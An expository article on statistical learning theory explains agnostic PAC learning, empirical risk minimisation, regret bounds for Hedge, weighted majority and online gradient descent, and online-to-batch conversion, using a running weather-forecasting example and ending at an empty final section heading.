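# From no-regret online learning to agnostic PAC learning without empirical risk minimisation

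## What are agnostic PAC learning, empirical risk minimisation and regret?

Statistical learning theory is the mathematical study of learning from examples. Its central question is when a rule chosen using finitely many examples will also predict well on new ones, and how many examples that takes. The standard model is probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. In 1992 David Haussler formalised the "agnostic" version, which drops Valiant's assumption that a perfect rule exists. The standard method is empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which picks the rule that does best on the given examples from among the rules under consideration.

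An online learner predicts one example at a time and sees the correct answer after each prediction. Theorists judge it by its regret, which is its total loss minus the total loss of the best fixed rule in hindsight. A theorem connects regret to agnostic PAC learning. If the learner's regret grows slowly enough and the examples are independent draws from one source, the rules it used along the way can be combined into a predictor that meets the agnostic PAC standard. This construction never searches for the rule with the lowest error on the training data, which is hard to reconcile with the common picture of machine learning as fitting the data and hoping that the fit carries over to new examples.

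### Risk and training error

Suppose a weather service has 1,000 rules for forecasting rain, which stay fixed as data come in. Each rule takes this morning's measurements, such as pressure and humidity, and predicts whether it will rain tomorrow. We call the measurements x and the outcome y, with y = 1 for rain and y = 0 for a dry day. The pair (x, y) is an example, and the set of rules is the hypothesis class H, which has N = 1,000 members.

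A loss function ℓ(p, y) measures how bad the forecast p was when the outcome was y. All losses here lie between 0 and 1. The simplest choice is the 0–1 loss, which is 0 for a correct forecast and 1 for a wrong one.

The statistical setting adds the assumption that each example is a pair (x, y) drawn independently from the same probability distribution D, which the learner does not know. Such a sample is called "i.i.d.", short for independent and identically distributed. We make this assumption for now, although real weather violates it because wet days cluster.

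Two numbers then describe each rule h. Its risk is the expected loss on a fresh example:

L(h) = E[ℓ(h(x), y)], with (x, y) drawn from D.

Its training error, or empirical risk, is the average loss on the n examples in the sample:

L̂(h) = (1/n) · Σ ℓ(h(xₜ), yₜ), summing over t = 1, …, n.

The service needs low risk but can compute only training error, and the two can differ greatly. *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) gives the example of a predictor that memorises the sample. It outputs the recorded answer for any x in the sample and 0 for every other x. Its training error is zero on any sample in which no x appears with two different answers. But if x varies continuously and the true answer is 1 half the time, a new x will almost never match a recorded one, so the predictor's risk is 1/2, the same as guessing by coin flip.

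### The agnostic PAC standard

The agnostic definition of success compares a learner that sees only the sample with the best rule in H, because zero risk can be impossible. Two mornings with identical measurements can lead to different afternoons. If it rains after 70% of mornings of a certain kind, even a forecaster who knew D would be wrong on 30% of them.

Here is the definition. A learner is an agnostic PAC learner for H if, for every ε and δ between 0 and 1, there is a sample size n(ε, δ) with the following property. For every distribution D, when the learner receives at least n(ε, δ) i.i.d. examples from D, it outputs a predictor ĥ such that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

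L(ĥ) ≤ min L(h) + ε, where the minimum runs over all h in H.

The difference between L(ĥ) and that minimum is the excess risk. The ε is the "approximately" in the name and the δ is the "probably". Both are needed because a finite sample always misses some detail of D, and there is always a small chance of drawing an unrepresentative sample, such as a month of rain in a desert. The sample size must be fixed before D is chosen, so the same size has to work for every distribution, including the hardest ones.

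Valiant's original setting, the realisable case, also assumes that some rule in H has risk zero. The minimum on the right-hand side is then zero, so the learner must achieve risk at most ε. This is far easier because a single mistake is enough to eliminate a rule. A rule with risk above ε makes no error on n independent examples with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−εn). With N rules, the probability that at least one such rule makes no error is at most N·e^(−εn), so n ≥ ln(N/δ)/ε examples are enough. For the 1,000 rain rules with ε = δ = 0.05, this is 199 days.

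In the agnostic case, even the best rule makes mistakes. The learner has to distinguish a rule that errs, say, 20% of the time from one that errs 25% of the time, which takes many more examples than if the best rule made no mistakes.

The definition does not require ĥ to belong to H. A proper learner always outputs a member of H. An improper learner may output something else, such as a majority vote over several rules, but its error is still compared with that of the best single member of H. The distinction matters here because building a PAC learner from an online learner often produces a vote or an average, which may lie outside H.

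### Empirical risk minimisation and its guarantee

ERM is the obvious proper learner. It computes the training error of every rule in H and outputs one with the lowest. The memoriser shows that ERM can fail badly when H is too rich, but ERM works when H is finite. *Lecture 3* (Krishnamurthy, 2017) gives a short proof in two steps, one about the sample and one about the rule that ERM picks.

Start with a single rule h, fixed before the data arrive. Its training error is an average of n independent numbers between 0 and 1, each with expected value L(h). Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far such averages stray, gives for any s > 0

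P(|L̂(h) − L(h)| > s) ≤ 2·exp(−2ns²).

This does not apply directly to the rule that ERM outputs, because ERM chooses the rule with the lowest training error after looking at the data. Suppose all 1,000 rain rules guess by independent fair coin flips, and the sample has ten days in it. Any particular rule gets all ten right with probability 1/1,024, but the chance that at least one of the thousand does is about 62%. ERM would then output a rule with a training error of zero and a true error of 1/2.

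The remedy is to demand that all N training errors be accurate at once. The union bound is the elementary fact that the probability that at least one of several bad events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. Adding up Hoeffding's bound over the N rules gives

P(some h in H has |L̂(h) − L(h)| > s) ≤ 2N·exp(−2ns²).

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for s gives s = √(ln(2N/δ)/(2n)). So with probability at least 1 − δ, every rule's training error is within s of its risk.

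Now let ĥ be the rule that ERM picks and h⋆ the rule with the lowest risk. On such a sample,

L(ĥ) ≤ L̂(ĥ) + s ≤ L̂(h⋆) + s ≤ L(h⋆) + 2s.

The middle inequality is the only place where minimisation enters: ĥ has the lowest training error, so in particular it does no worse on the sample than h⋆. The outer two swap risk for training error and back again, at a price of s each time. The result is the finite-class guarantee for ERM. With probability at least 1 − δ,

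excess risk ≤ 2√(ln(2N/δ)/(2n)).

An approximate ERM, which only comes within some stated amount of the lowest training error, pays that amount on top.

Only the first inequality needs the union bound. It concerns a rule picked using the sample, so the proof must control all N rules together, which is the only source of the dependence on N. The last inequality concerns h⋆, which depends on D and not on the sample, so Hoeffding's inequality for a single fixed rule would cover it.

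For the rain rules, δ = 0.05 makes ln(2N/δ) about 10.6. With 10,000 days of data the bound is about 0.046, so if the best rule is wrong on 20% of days, ERM's choice is very probably wrong on less than 25%. Reducing the bound to 0.05 takes 8,478 days, or about 23 years, against 199 days in the realisable case, because the number of days grows with 1/ε² rather than 1/ε. The size of the class matters much less, since N appears only inside a logarithm. A million rules instead of a thousand would raise the 8,478 days to about 14,000. The extra days can be worth collecting, because the best rule in a larger class may be more accurate.

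### The fundamental theorem

The proof above relies on a property called uniform convergence. A class has this property if, for every ε and δ, there is a sample size beyond which, for every distribution D, the training errors of all hypotheses in the class are simultaneously within ε of their risks with probability at least 1 − δ. *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, 2024) describes it with Mikhail Belkin's phrase "what you see is what you get". The chain of inequalities above applies unchanged to any class with uniform convergence, so ERM is an agnostic PAC learner for every such class.

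Counting the hypotheses in a class only works if the class is finite, and many natural classes are infinite. For example, the rule "rain if the pressure is below a" gives a different hypothesis for every number a. For infinite classes, the VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, replaces the count. A class shatters a finite set of points if, for every way of labelling them with 0s and 1s, some hypothesis in the class produces exactly that labelling. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the class shatters, or infinity if the class shatters arbitrarily large sets.

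Pressure thresholds have VC dimension 1. A threshold can give any single day either label, but if two days have different pressures, no threshold can label the lower-pressure day dry and the higher-pressure day wet. Intervals on a line have VC dimension 2, and rectangles in the plane with sides parallel to the axes have VC dimension 4. A finite class of N rules cannot shatter more than log₂ N points, so the 1,000 rain rules can shatter at most nine. The VC dimension equals the number of adjustable parameters in these geometric examples, but not in general. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David mention a family of sine-based classifiers with one parameter and infinite VC dimension.

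The fundamental theorem of statistical learning concerns yes/no labels and the 0–1 loss. For any hypothesis class H, the following conditions are equivalent:

- H has finite VC dimension.
- H has uniform convergence.
- Every ERM rule is an agnostic PAC learner for H.
- Some agnostic PAC learner for H exists.

It is surprising that the last condition implies the others, because this means that no cleverer method can learn a class on which ERM fails. If H has infinite VC dimension, then for any n it shatters some set of 2n points. If D is supported on those points and the labels are arbitrary, a sample of n examples reveals the labels of at most half of them. It gives no information about the rest, because every way of labelling the rest agrees with some hypothesis in H. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David show that for every learner there is then a distribution on which some h in H has zero risk,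 while the learner's output has risk at least 1/8 with probability at least 1/7.

For a class of VC dimension d, agnostic learning needs a number of examples proportional to (d + ln(1/δ))/ε², and ERM succeeds with that many, up to a constant factor. So in the worst case over distributions, no other learner can reduce the number of examples ERM needs by more than a constant factor.

Together, these facts mean that if a class is learnable at all for yes/no prediction, minimising training error learns it with close to the fewest examples possible. A theorist who only wants to know whether a class is learnable therefore needs to consider no other algorithm. Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and colleagues (2010), in *Learnability, Stability and Uniform Convergence*, call this equivalence the "long-standing answer" to the question of what is learnable, but show that it fails for more general learning problems.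 Sterkenburg takes the theorem as a real justification for ERM, with reservations. One is that the guarantee describes how reliable the method is before anyone draws the sample, and strictly does not apply to the particular rule the method produces.

Jesse Hoogland criticised ERM as a muddled framework for thinking about learning. Vinayak Pathak, who has written papers on ERM and its variants, replied on a forum that ERM isn't a framework. He argued that theorists first chose PAC learning as the problem to solve, and that once that choice is made, "ERM is the solution". Hoogland later agreed with the reply. Pathak acknowledged that the choice of problem is debatable, mainly because PAC learning requires success even on the worst-case distribution.

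But the theorem does not justify the definite article. (Earlier in the same reply, Pathak had written "a solution", which is safer.) The theorem shows that every ERM rule succeeds on a learnable class of yes/no predictors. It does not imply that every successful learner is an ERM rule, or that a proof of success must use training error.

### Online learning and regret

Online learning starts without a sample and without a distribution. Shalev-Shwartz (2011), in *Online Learning and Online Convex Optimization*, describes it as a game in rounds. In round t:

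1. The learner receives a question xₜ, such as this morning's measurements.
2. The learner announces a forecast pₜ.
3. The true answer yₜ arrives.
4. The learner suffers the loss ℓ(pₜ, yₜ) and may revise its method before round t + 1.

There is no separate training phase. The weather service forecasts on the first day, knowing nothing, and that day's loss counts as much as any other.

After n rounds, the learner's regret relative to H is

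Σ ℓ(pₜ, yₜ) − min Σ ℓ(h(xₜ), yₜ),

where both sums run over t = 1, …, n and the minimum is over h in H. Suppose that over 10,000 days the service's forecasts were wrong 2,300 times, while the best of the 1,000 rules would have been wrong 2,150 times. The regret is 150, or 0.015 per day. Nobody knew on the first day which rule would turn out best, which is what makes the comparison demanding. Regret can also be negative, because the learner may follow one rule in winter and another in summer, and each competitor is a single rule for the whole run.

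Regret is sublinear if regret divided by n tends to zero as n grows. For large n, the learner's average loss then exceeds that of the best fixed rule by an arbitrarily small amount, if at all. But a learner with zero regret may still forecast badly if all 1,000 rules do. Agnostic PAC learning has the same limitation, since it also measures success against the best rule in H.

The definition of regret, by contrast, does not involve D. It contains no expectation over examples and no assumption about their source. The examples may be i.i.d., vary with the seasons, follow a fixed formula, or even come from an opponent who reacts to the learner, as spammers react to a spam filter. Both sums run over the examples that actually occurred, so regret is defined for each individual sequence.

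Low regret is impossible on these terms if the learner must make strict yes/no forecasts. Shalev-Shwartz gives an example due to Thomas Cover, in which H contains only two rules, "always yes" and "always no", and the opponent waits for each forecast and then declares the opposite answer to be true. The learner is wrong in all n rounds. One of the two rules matches at least half of the answers, so it is wrong in at most n/2 rounds. Any learner's regret is therefore at least n/2, so it grows in proportion to n.

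Letting the learner randomise its predictions solves this problem. In each round, the learner chooses a probability pₜ, predicts yes with that probability, and suffers the expected loss |pₜ − yₜ|. The opponent may know the learner's method and even pₜ, but must choose yₜ without seeing the result of the random draw. Under these rules, there are algorithms for every finite class that have sublinear regret on every sequence.

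A regret bound covers the n rounds already played but gives no guarantee about round n + 1, and no such guarantee is possible if an opponent chooses the sequence. Still, the learner makes each forecast before seeing the answer used to score it, whereas ERM computes its training error on the same answers it used to pick its rule.

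## How can an algorithm keep its regret small on any sequence?

An obvious way to forecast online is to repeat ERM every day. Each morning, the weather service adds up each rule's past losses and uses the rule with the lowest total. Theorists call this method follow the leader, and Livni (2017) notes in *Expert Advice (Hedge Algorithm) & Online To Batch* that it is the same as ERM. It often works well, but its regret is linear on some very simple sequences.

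### Follow the leader

Two rules, A and B, forecast the chance of rain each day. On the first day A forecasts 50% and B forecasts 0%. The day stays dry, so A loses 0.5 and B loses nothing. From then on the rules disagree every day and take turns being right. The losses, written as (A's loss, B's loss), are (0.5, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0), (0, 1), and so on. This sequence of losses comes from *Follow the Leader If You Can, Hedge If You Must* (de Rooij, van Erven and colleagues, 2013).

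After day 1, B leads, so the learner uses B on day 2, when B is wrong. The total losses are then 0.5 for A and 1 for B. The learner switches to A for day 3, when A is wrong, and B leads again with a loss of 1 to A's 1.5. The pattern repeats, and over 100 days the learner loses at least 99, while A loses 49.5 and B loses 50. Over n days, the learner loses about n and the better rule about n/2, so the regret is about n/2.

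Follow the leader has large regret only on rather special sequences. De Rooij and colleagues prove that its regret is at most the number of times one rule overtakes another for the lead. The lead changes every day in the bad sequence, but if the losses are i.i.d. and one rule is better on average than all the others, it almost surely changes only finitely often.

The learner loses so much because a lead of half a point is enough to move all of its weight from one rule to the other. A learner that put half of its weight on each rule every day would lose only 49.75 over the same 100 days. But if one rule is better, a permanent even split keeps half the weight on the worse one. The learner therefore needs to shift its weight gradually towards the better rule.

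### Exponential weights

The standard way to do this is the exponential weights algorithm, which Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire named Hedge. It has one adjustable number, the learning rate η > 0, and works as follows:

1. Every rule i starts with weight v₁(i) = 1.
2. In round t, the learner divides each weight by the total weight Vₜ. This gives the rule's share, wₜ(i) = vₜ(i)/Vₜ. The learner picks a rule at random, using the shares as probabilities, and makes that rule's forecast.
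3. When the answer arrives, the learner works out the loss ℓₜ(i) of every rule, including those it did not pick, and sets vₜ₊₁(i) = vₜ(i)·exp(−η·ℓₜ(i)).

The learner's expected loss in round t is the average of the rules' losses weighted by their shares, Σ wₜ(i)·ℓₜ(i). If all the rules make yes/no forecasts, the learner forecasts rain with probability equal to the combined share of the rules that forecast rain.

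Here are the first three rounds of the bad sequence with η = ln 2 ≈ 0.69. At this learning rate, a loss of 1 halves a rule's weight and a loss of 0.5 multiplies it by about 0.71. Follow the leader splits the tie in round 1 evenly.

| Round | Losses (A, B) | Shares (A, B) | Hedge's expected loss | Follow the leader's loss | Weights afterwards (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5, 0 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.71, 1.00 |
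| 2 | 0, 1 | 0.41, 0.59 | 0.59 | 1 | 0.71, 0.50 |
| 3 | 1, 0 | 0.59, 0.41 | 0.59 | 1 | 0.35, 0.50 |

Hedge has lost 1.42 in total and follow the leader 2.25, while the better rule has lost 1. After round 3 the shares are back at 0.41 and 0.59, so the pattern repeats and Hedge keeps losing about 0.586 a day. The better rule loses 0.5 a day on average, so Hedge's regret still grows linearly at this learning rate, but much more slowly than follow the leader's.

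A smaller η fixes this if it suits the number of rounds. For n = 100, the recommended value (derived below) is about 0.24. Hedge then loses about 0.529 on each day after the first, and its regret over the 100 days is about 3.2, compared with 49.75 for follow the leader.

### Why Hedge works on every sequence

The proof tracks the total weight Vₜ from the first round to the last. Every loss the learner suffers lowers the total, but the total cannot fall very far if some rule does well, because that rule keeps much of its weight. So the learner's loss cannot be much larger than the best rule's. Mohri, in *Online Learning Basics*, and de Rooij and colleagues both give versions of this proof.

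Let C⋆ be the total loss of the best rule over n rounds. This rule's final weight is exp(−ηC⋆), and the total is at least as large as any one weight. The total starts at V₁ = N, so

ln(Vₙ₊₁/V₁) ≥ −ηC⋆ − ln N.

Now consider a single round. By the definition of the update,

Vₜ₊₁/Vₜ = Σ wₜ(i)·exp(−η·ℓₜ(i)).

The right-hand side is the expected value of exp(−ηX), where X is the loss of a rule drawn at random according to the shares. Hoeffding's lemma, the result behind the inequality of the same name, bounds such expectations. For any random X between 0 and 1, ln E[exp(−ηX)] ≤ −η·E[X] + η²/8. Here E[X] is the learner's expected loss in round t. Adding up the n rounds, and writing C for the learner's total expected loss, gives

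ln(Vₙ₊₁/V₁) ≤ −ηC + nη²/8.

The two bounds are on the same quantity. Putting them together and dividing by η gives

C − C⋆ ≤ (ln N)/η + ηn/8.

The left-hand side is the regret. The choice η = √(8 ln N/n) makes the two terms on the right equal, and the result is

regret ≤ √(n ln N/2).

This argument requires no assumption about where the examples come from. Hoeffding's lemma needs a random variable, but the randomness comes from the learner's own draw of a rule.

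For the weather service, with 1,000 rules and 10,000 days, the bound is 186, or less than 0.02 a day. A million rules would raise it only to 263. The recommended η is about 0.074, so each wrong forecast reduces a rule's weight by only about 7%. These reductions compound, so a rule with 100 more mistakes than another ends up with about 1/1,700 of the other's weight.

When η is tiny, the shares hardly change and the first term, (ln N)/η, is huge. When η is very large, the second term dominates, and as η goes to infinity, Hedge becomes follow the leader.

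The recommended η depends on n, which the service may not know in advance. The service can instead run Hedge for 1 round, then restart it for 2, then 4, then 8, and so on, each time with the η suited to that block. Mohri shows that this "doubling trick" multiplies the leading term of the bound by about 3.4. If η instead shrinks as √(8 ln N/t), the factor is only about 2.

No algorithm can improve on the growth rate √n in the worst case. Suppose a fair coin toss decides each day which of two rules loses 1 and which loses 0. Every learner then has an expected loss of n/2 over n days, because past tosses give no information about the next one. But the rule that turns out better usually loses less than n/2, because n tosses rarely split evenly. Mohri shows that the expected regret is at least √(n/8), or about 0.35√n. Hedge's upper bound for two rules is about 0.59√n.

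The bound is empty when N is infinite, as it is for the pressure thresholds, so infinite classes of classifiers need a further idea.

### Why the learner must not round its forecasts

A weather service may not want to make random forecasts. It could instead predict rain whenever the rules that predict rain hold more than half of the weight. *The Weighted Majority Algorithm* (Littlestone and Warmuth, 1992) describes this method, which multiplies the weight of each mistaken rule by a fixed number β below 1.

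The total weight again gives a bound. Whenever the majority is wrong, at least half of the weight was on the wrong side, so the total falls to at most (1 + β)/2 of its previous value. If the best rule makes m mistakes, its final weight is at least β^m. Comparing the two, Littlestone and Warmuth get

mistakes ≤ (ln N + m·ln(1/β)) / ln(2/(1 + β)).

In the previous section's example, the best of 1,000 rules made 2,150 mistakes in 10,000 days. With β = 0.9, this bound guarantees that the majority vote makes at most 4,550 mistakes. Hedge's bound guarantees at most 2,336 mistakes in expectation.

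As β approaches 1, the factor multiplying m falls towards 2 but never below it. No deterministic learner can guarantee a smaller factor, because Cover's opponent can work out the learner's forecasts in advance and make it wrong at least twice as often as the better of two constant rules. A deterministic learner therefore cannot guarantee regret that grows like √n.

Randomising removes this factor of two. If the shares put 53% on rain and the opponent declares a dry day, the randomised prediction has an expected loss of only 0.53, whereas the majority vote would lose 1. Randomising helps because a small change in the shares makes only a small change in the expected loss, which isn't true of the majority vote because it rounds 0.53 up to 1.

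The service does not need the random draw if it may announce "53%" and incur the loss |0.53 − y|. More generally, Mohri proves the same √(n ln N/2) bound for a learner that announces the weighted average of the rules' forecasts, as long as the loss is a convex function of the forecast. A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never runs below the graph.

### Online gradient descent

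Convexity also lets the learner compete with infinitely many predictors at once. Suppose the service wants to predict the amount of rain as a weighted sum of the measurements, ⟨w, x⟩ = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …, where the vector w lists the coefficients. Every w is a different predictor, so the learner cannot keep a separate weight for each. But the loss |⟨w, x⟩ − y| is convex in w, so the learner can use its slope to decide which way to move w.

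In the general problem, the learner picks a vector wₜ of length at most B in each round, then sees a convex loss function fₜ and incurs the loss fₜ(wₜ). The competitors are all fixed vectors u of length at most B. Each fₜ must be L-Lipschitz, which means that moving w by distance r changes the loss by at most L·r. This constant L is unrelated to the risk L(h). In the rainfall example, L can be any upper bound on the length of the measurement vectors x. The losses no longer have to lie between 0 and 1.

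Both the losses and the vectors must be bounded. Hazan (2021) points out in *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* that if losses were unbounded, an opponent could make the first round's loss so large, and the later ones so small, that the learner would never recover from the first.

Online gradient descent starts at w₁ = 0. After each round it computes the gradient gₜ of fₜ at wₜ, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and takes a small step the other way, to wₜ − ηgₜ. In the rainfall example, this step subtracts ηx from w if the forecast was too high and adds ηx if it was too low. If the new vector is longer than B, the algorithm shortens it to length B. At a kink in the loss, where there is no gradient, the algorithm can use a "subgradient", the slope of any line that touches the loss function at that point and never rises above it.

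The proof in Kakade, in *Online Convex Programming and Gradient Descent*, tracks the squared distance from wₜ to a competitor u. Fix any u of length at most B. A convex function lies above its tangents, so

fₜ(wₜ) − fₜ(u) ≤ ⟨gₜ, wₜ − u⟩.

The left-hand side is the learner's regret against u in round t. The right-hand side appears again when one expands the squared distance to u after the step:

‖wₜ − ηgₜ − u‖² = ‖wₜ − u‖² − 2η⟨gₜ, wₜ − u⟩ + η²‖gₜ‖².

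Shortening the vector to length B never takes it further from u, because u is itself inside the ball of radius B. So ‖wₜ₊₁ − u‖² is at most the right-hand side. The Lipschitz condition gives ‖gₜ‖ ≤ L. Rearranging,

⟨gₜ, wₜ − u⟩ ≤ (‖wₜ − u‖² − ‖wₜ₊₁ − u‖²)/(2η) + ηL²/2.

When one adds this up over all rounds, the distances cancel except for the first and the last. The first is at most B², since w₁ = 0, and the last enters with a minus sign, so one can drop it. This leaves

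regret ≤ B²/(2η) + ηnL²/2.

With η = B/(L√n), the two terms are equal and the regret is at most BL√n.

Whenever the learner does much worse than u, its next step takes it closer to u. It starts at a distance of at most B from u, and the distance cannot fall below zero, which limits how often this can happen. The bound does not depend on the number of coordinates, so it is the same for a vector of two coefficients as for a vector of a million, if B and L are the same.

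Shalev-Shwartz gives an example of this kind on which follow the leader does even worse than before. In each round the learner picks a number w between −1 and 1, and the loss is zₜ·w, where z₁ = −0.5 and the later values alternate between 1 and −1. Follow the leader jumps between 1 and −1 and loses 1 in every round after the first, while the fixed choice w = 0 loses nothing. Online gradient descent with η = 1/√n moves between η/2 and −η/2. Over 10,000 rounds it loses about 50, while follow the leader loses about 10,000.

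### Follow the regularised leader

Hedge multiplies weights and gradient descent adds vectors, but both are versions of one method. Follow the regularised leader chooses

wₜ = the w that minimises f₁(w) + … + fₜ₋₁(w) + R(w),

where R is a fixed function called the regulariser. Without R this is follow the leader. The regulariser makes some vectors more expensive than others from the start, so that one round's loss cannot move the minimum very far.

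Suppose first that the losses are linear, fₜ(w) = ⟨gₜ, w⟩, and that w can be any vector. With R(w) = ‖w‖²/(2η), setting the derivative to zero gives wₜ = −η(g₁ + … + gₜ₋₁). Each round adds −ηgₜ to the vector, which is online gradient descent. If we require ‖w‖ ≤ B, the minimiser is the same vector, scaled down to length B if it is longer. The version above instead does this scaling after every step and continues from the result, but the bound BL√n holds for both.

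To get Hedge, let w be a list of non-negative shares that add up to 1, and let fₜ(w) be the expected loss Σ w(i)·ℓₜ(i). The regulariser is now R(w) = (1/η)·Σ w(i)·ln w(i), the negative entropy divided by η, which is lowest when all the shares are equal. At the minimum of total loss plus R, the derivative with respect to w(i) must be the same for every rule i, so (rule i's total loss so far) + (ln w(i))/η is the same constant for all i. This makes w(i) proportional to exp(−η × rule i's total loss), which is Hedge's share.

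If the losses are convex but not linear, the learner first replaces each fₜ with the linear loss ⟨gₜ, w⟩. By the tangent inequality in the last proof, its regret on the original losses is at most its regret on the linear ones.

A single argument bounds the regret of the whole family. Imagine a learner that could use wₜ₊₁ in round t, which would require seeing the loss in advance. With no regulariser, this learner would have no regret at all. The proof is by induction. Suppose that its total loss over the first n − 1 rounds is at most that of any fixed vector, and so at most that of wₙ₊₁. In round n it uses wₙ₊₁ itself, so over all n rounds it still does no worse than wₙ₊₁, which is the best fixed vector by definition. Treating R as the loss of an extra round before the first gives Shalev-Shwartz's general bound for the real learner:

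regret against u ≤ R(u) − R(w₁) + Σ (fₜ(wₜ) − fₜ(wₜ₊₁)).

The sum measures how much the learner would gain by making each next day's choice a day early, which is small if the choices are stable. The difference R(u) − R(w₁) is the amount that regularising for stability adds to the bound. For follow the leader this difference is zero, but the sum can grow like n. The difference is (ln N)/η for Hedge and at most B²/(2η) for gradient descent, which match the first terms in the two direct proofs. The general argument gives a slightly looser second term, and for gradient descent the resulting bound is larger by a factor of √2.

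The choice of regulariser can greatly affect the regret bound. If we run gradient descent on the shares of the 1,000 rain rules, the bound grows like √(nN), because the vector of losses can have length √N. For 10,000 days this bound is about 3,200, whereas the entropy regulariser gives 186. Orabona (2019), in *Online Learning*, presents nearly the whole subject as instances of follow the regularised leader and a close relative, online mirror descent.

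### Where the methods came from

The earliest of these results come from game theory. *Conditional Universal Consistency* credits David Blackwell (1956) and James Hannan (1957) with the first rules that do as well in the long run as if the player had known the frequencies of the opponent's moves. Hannan's strategies play against the opponent's past moves, and *A Conversation with James Hannan* notes that his research applies to choosing the best forecaster. Chen (1997), in *Applications of Play Against Past Strategies in Repetitions of a Game*, describes Hannan's bounds on how much more these strategies lose than the best simple strategy for the opponent's actual mix of moves. This excess loss is essentially regret, though it isn't called that.

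Computer scientists came to the problem separately, around 1989. Littlestone and Warmuth wanted to combine a pool of prediction algorithms without knowing which was good, and made no probabilistic assumptions about the data. Vladimir Vovk developed a more general weighting method at about the same time. For some losses, its regret is much smaller than √n. Under the squared loss, for example, its regret is at most (ln N)/2 however long the sequence. *Online Convex Programming and Generalized Infinitesimal Gradient Ascent* (Zinkevich, 2003) then extended the approach from a finite list of experts to convex problems. According to *Online convex optimization in the bandit setting* (Flaxman, Kalai and McMahan, 2004), Zinkevich showed that plain gradient descent has regret of order √n on any sequence of convex costs.

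## How does low regret become a guarantee on new data?

The weather service wants a forecaster that predicts well on future days, but a regret bound alone cannot guarantee this. Adding the i.i.d. assumption makes a guarantee possible, so suppose again that the n examples are independent draws from D. The service runs an online learner over the examples once, keeps the hypotheses the learner used, and builds one predictor from them. This procedure is called online-to-batch conversion, where "batch" learning means learning from a whole sample at once.

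So far, the learner has announced each forecast after receiving xₜ. *Online to batch conversion* (Zhang, 2019) instead has the learner announce a hypothesis hₜ before xₜ arrives, which fixes its forecast for every possible xₜ. For Hedge, hₜ(x) is the combined share of the rules that forecast rain for x, and the loss is |hₜ(x) − y|. For gradient descent, hₜ(x) = ⟨wₜ, x⟩. The hypothesis hₜ does not have to belong to H. It may depend on examples 1 to t − 1, but not on example t or later ones.

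### The proof in expectation

Let h⋆ be the hypothesis in H with the lowest risk, and write Rₙ for the learner's regret after n rounds.

1. Suppose the first t − 1 examples are known. Then hₜ is fixed, and example t is a fresh draw from D. By the definition of risk, the expected loss of hₜ on example t is L(hₜ). Averaging over the earlier examples as well gives E[ℓ(hₜ(xₜ), yₜ)] = E[L(hₜ)].
2. Adding this up over the n rounds shows that the learner's expected total loss equals the expected sum of the risks, Σ E[L(hₜ)].
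3. By the definition of regret, the learner's total loss is Rₙ plus the smallest total loss of any hypothesis in H. That smallest total is at most the total loss of h⋆, so Σ ℓ(hₜ(xₜ), yₜ) ≤ Σ ℓ(h⋆(xₜ), yₜ) + Rₙ.
4. The choice of h⋆ depends on D and not on the sample. Its expected loss on each example is therefore L(h⋆), and its expected total is n·L(h⋆).

Taking expectations in step 3 and dividing by n gives

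(1/n) Σ E[L(hₜ)] ≤ L(h⋆) + E[Rₙ]/n.

The expected average risk of the learner's hypotheses exceeds the lowest risk in the class by at most the expected regret per round. For the 1,000 rain rules and 10,000 days, Hedge's regret is at most 186, so the expected average risk is at most 0.019 above the best rule's risk.

This argument does not use uniform convergence. In the example with 1,000 coin-flipping rules, the proof for ERM had to control all the rules together because ERM may output one that got all ten days right by luck. In the conversion proof, this lucky rule appears only in step 3, as the benchmark in the definition of regret, and h⋆ immediately replaces it. If the lucky rule has a total loss of 0, the learner's regret is about 5, because its expected loss over ten days of coin flips is 5. This is within Hedge's regret bound, which is 5.9 for ten rounds and 1,000 rules.

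The proof compares total loss with risk for only one member of H, which is fixed before the data arrive. The number of rules N enters only through the regret bound. Cesa-Bianchi, Conconi and Gentile (2004), in *On the generalization ability of on-line learning algorithms*, write that their regret tools are so powerful that they need "only very elementary statistical facts". The machine learning researcher Ben Recht goes further in *Arbitrary Geometry* (Theory of Computing Report, 2026), calling most generalisation bounds "artifacts of geometry". The phrase suits gradient descent, whose regret proof is about distances between vectors. But geometry alone doesn't guarantee anything about new data, since Step 1 fails if the service collects its examples in winter and forecasts in summer.

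### A guarantee with high probability

Agnostic PAC learning requires a bound that holds with probability at least 1 − δ, so both uses of expectation need replacing. Hoeffding's inequality is enough for h⋆, which is a single fixed rule. The learner's losses are harder to handle because hₜ depends on the earlier examples, so the n losses are not independent.

Define Zₜ = L(hₜ) − ℓ(hₜ(xₜ), yₜ), the amount by which the loss in round t falls short of the risk. Given the first t − 1 examples, the expected value of Zₜ is zero. This makes the Zₜ a martingale difference sequence, which Zhang compares to a gambler's winnings on a series of fair bets. The gambler may choose each stake after looking at the earlier results, but no choice makes the next bet favourable. If the stakes are limited, the total winnings after n bets are typically of order √n.

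The Azuma–Hoeffding inequality makes this precise. When the losses lie between 0 and 1, it gives

P((1/n) Σ Zₜ > s) ≤ exp(−2ns²),

which is the bound that Hoeffding's inequality gives for independent losses. Hsu (2017), in *Batch learning via online prediction*, uses it in this form, while Zhang uses a version with larger constants.

Allow a failure probability of δ/2 for the learner's losses and δ/2 for those of h⋆. Both inequalities then give s = √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)). With probability at least 1 − δ, the average risk is at most the learner's average loss plus s, and the training error of h⋆ is at most L(h⋆) + s. The definition of regret connects the two, as before:

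(1/n) Σ L(hₜ) ≤ L(h⋆) + Rₙ/n + 2√(ln(2/δ)/(2n)).

If the learner has a sublinear regret bound that holds on every sequence, the last two terms tend to zero at a rate that does not depend on D, as the PAC definition requires. For Hedge, Rₙ/n is at most √(ln N/(2n)), and solving for n shows that excess risk ε needs at most

n = (√(ln N/2) + √(2 ln(2/δ)))²/ε²

examples, rounded up. With 1,000 rules and ε = δ = 0.05, this is 8,372 days. The corresponding figure for ERM was 8,478.

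### How the bound compares with the one for ERM

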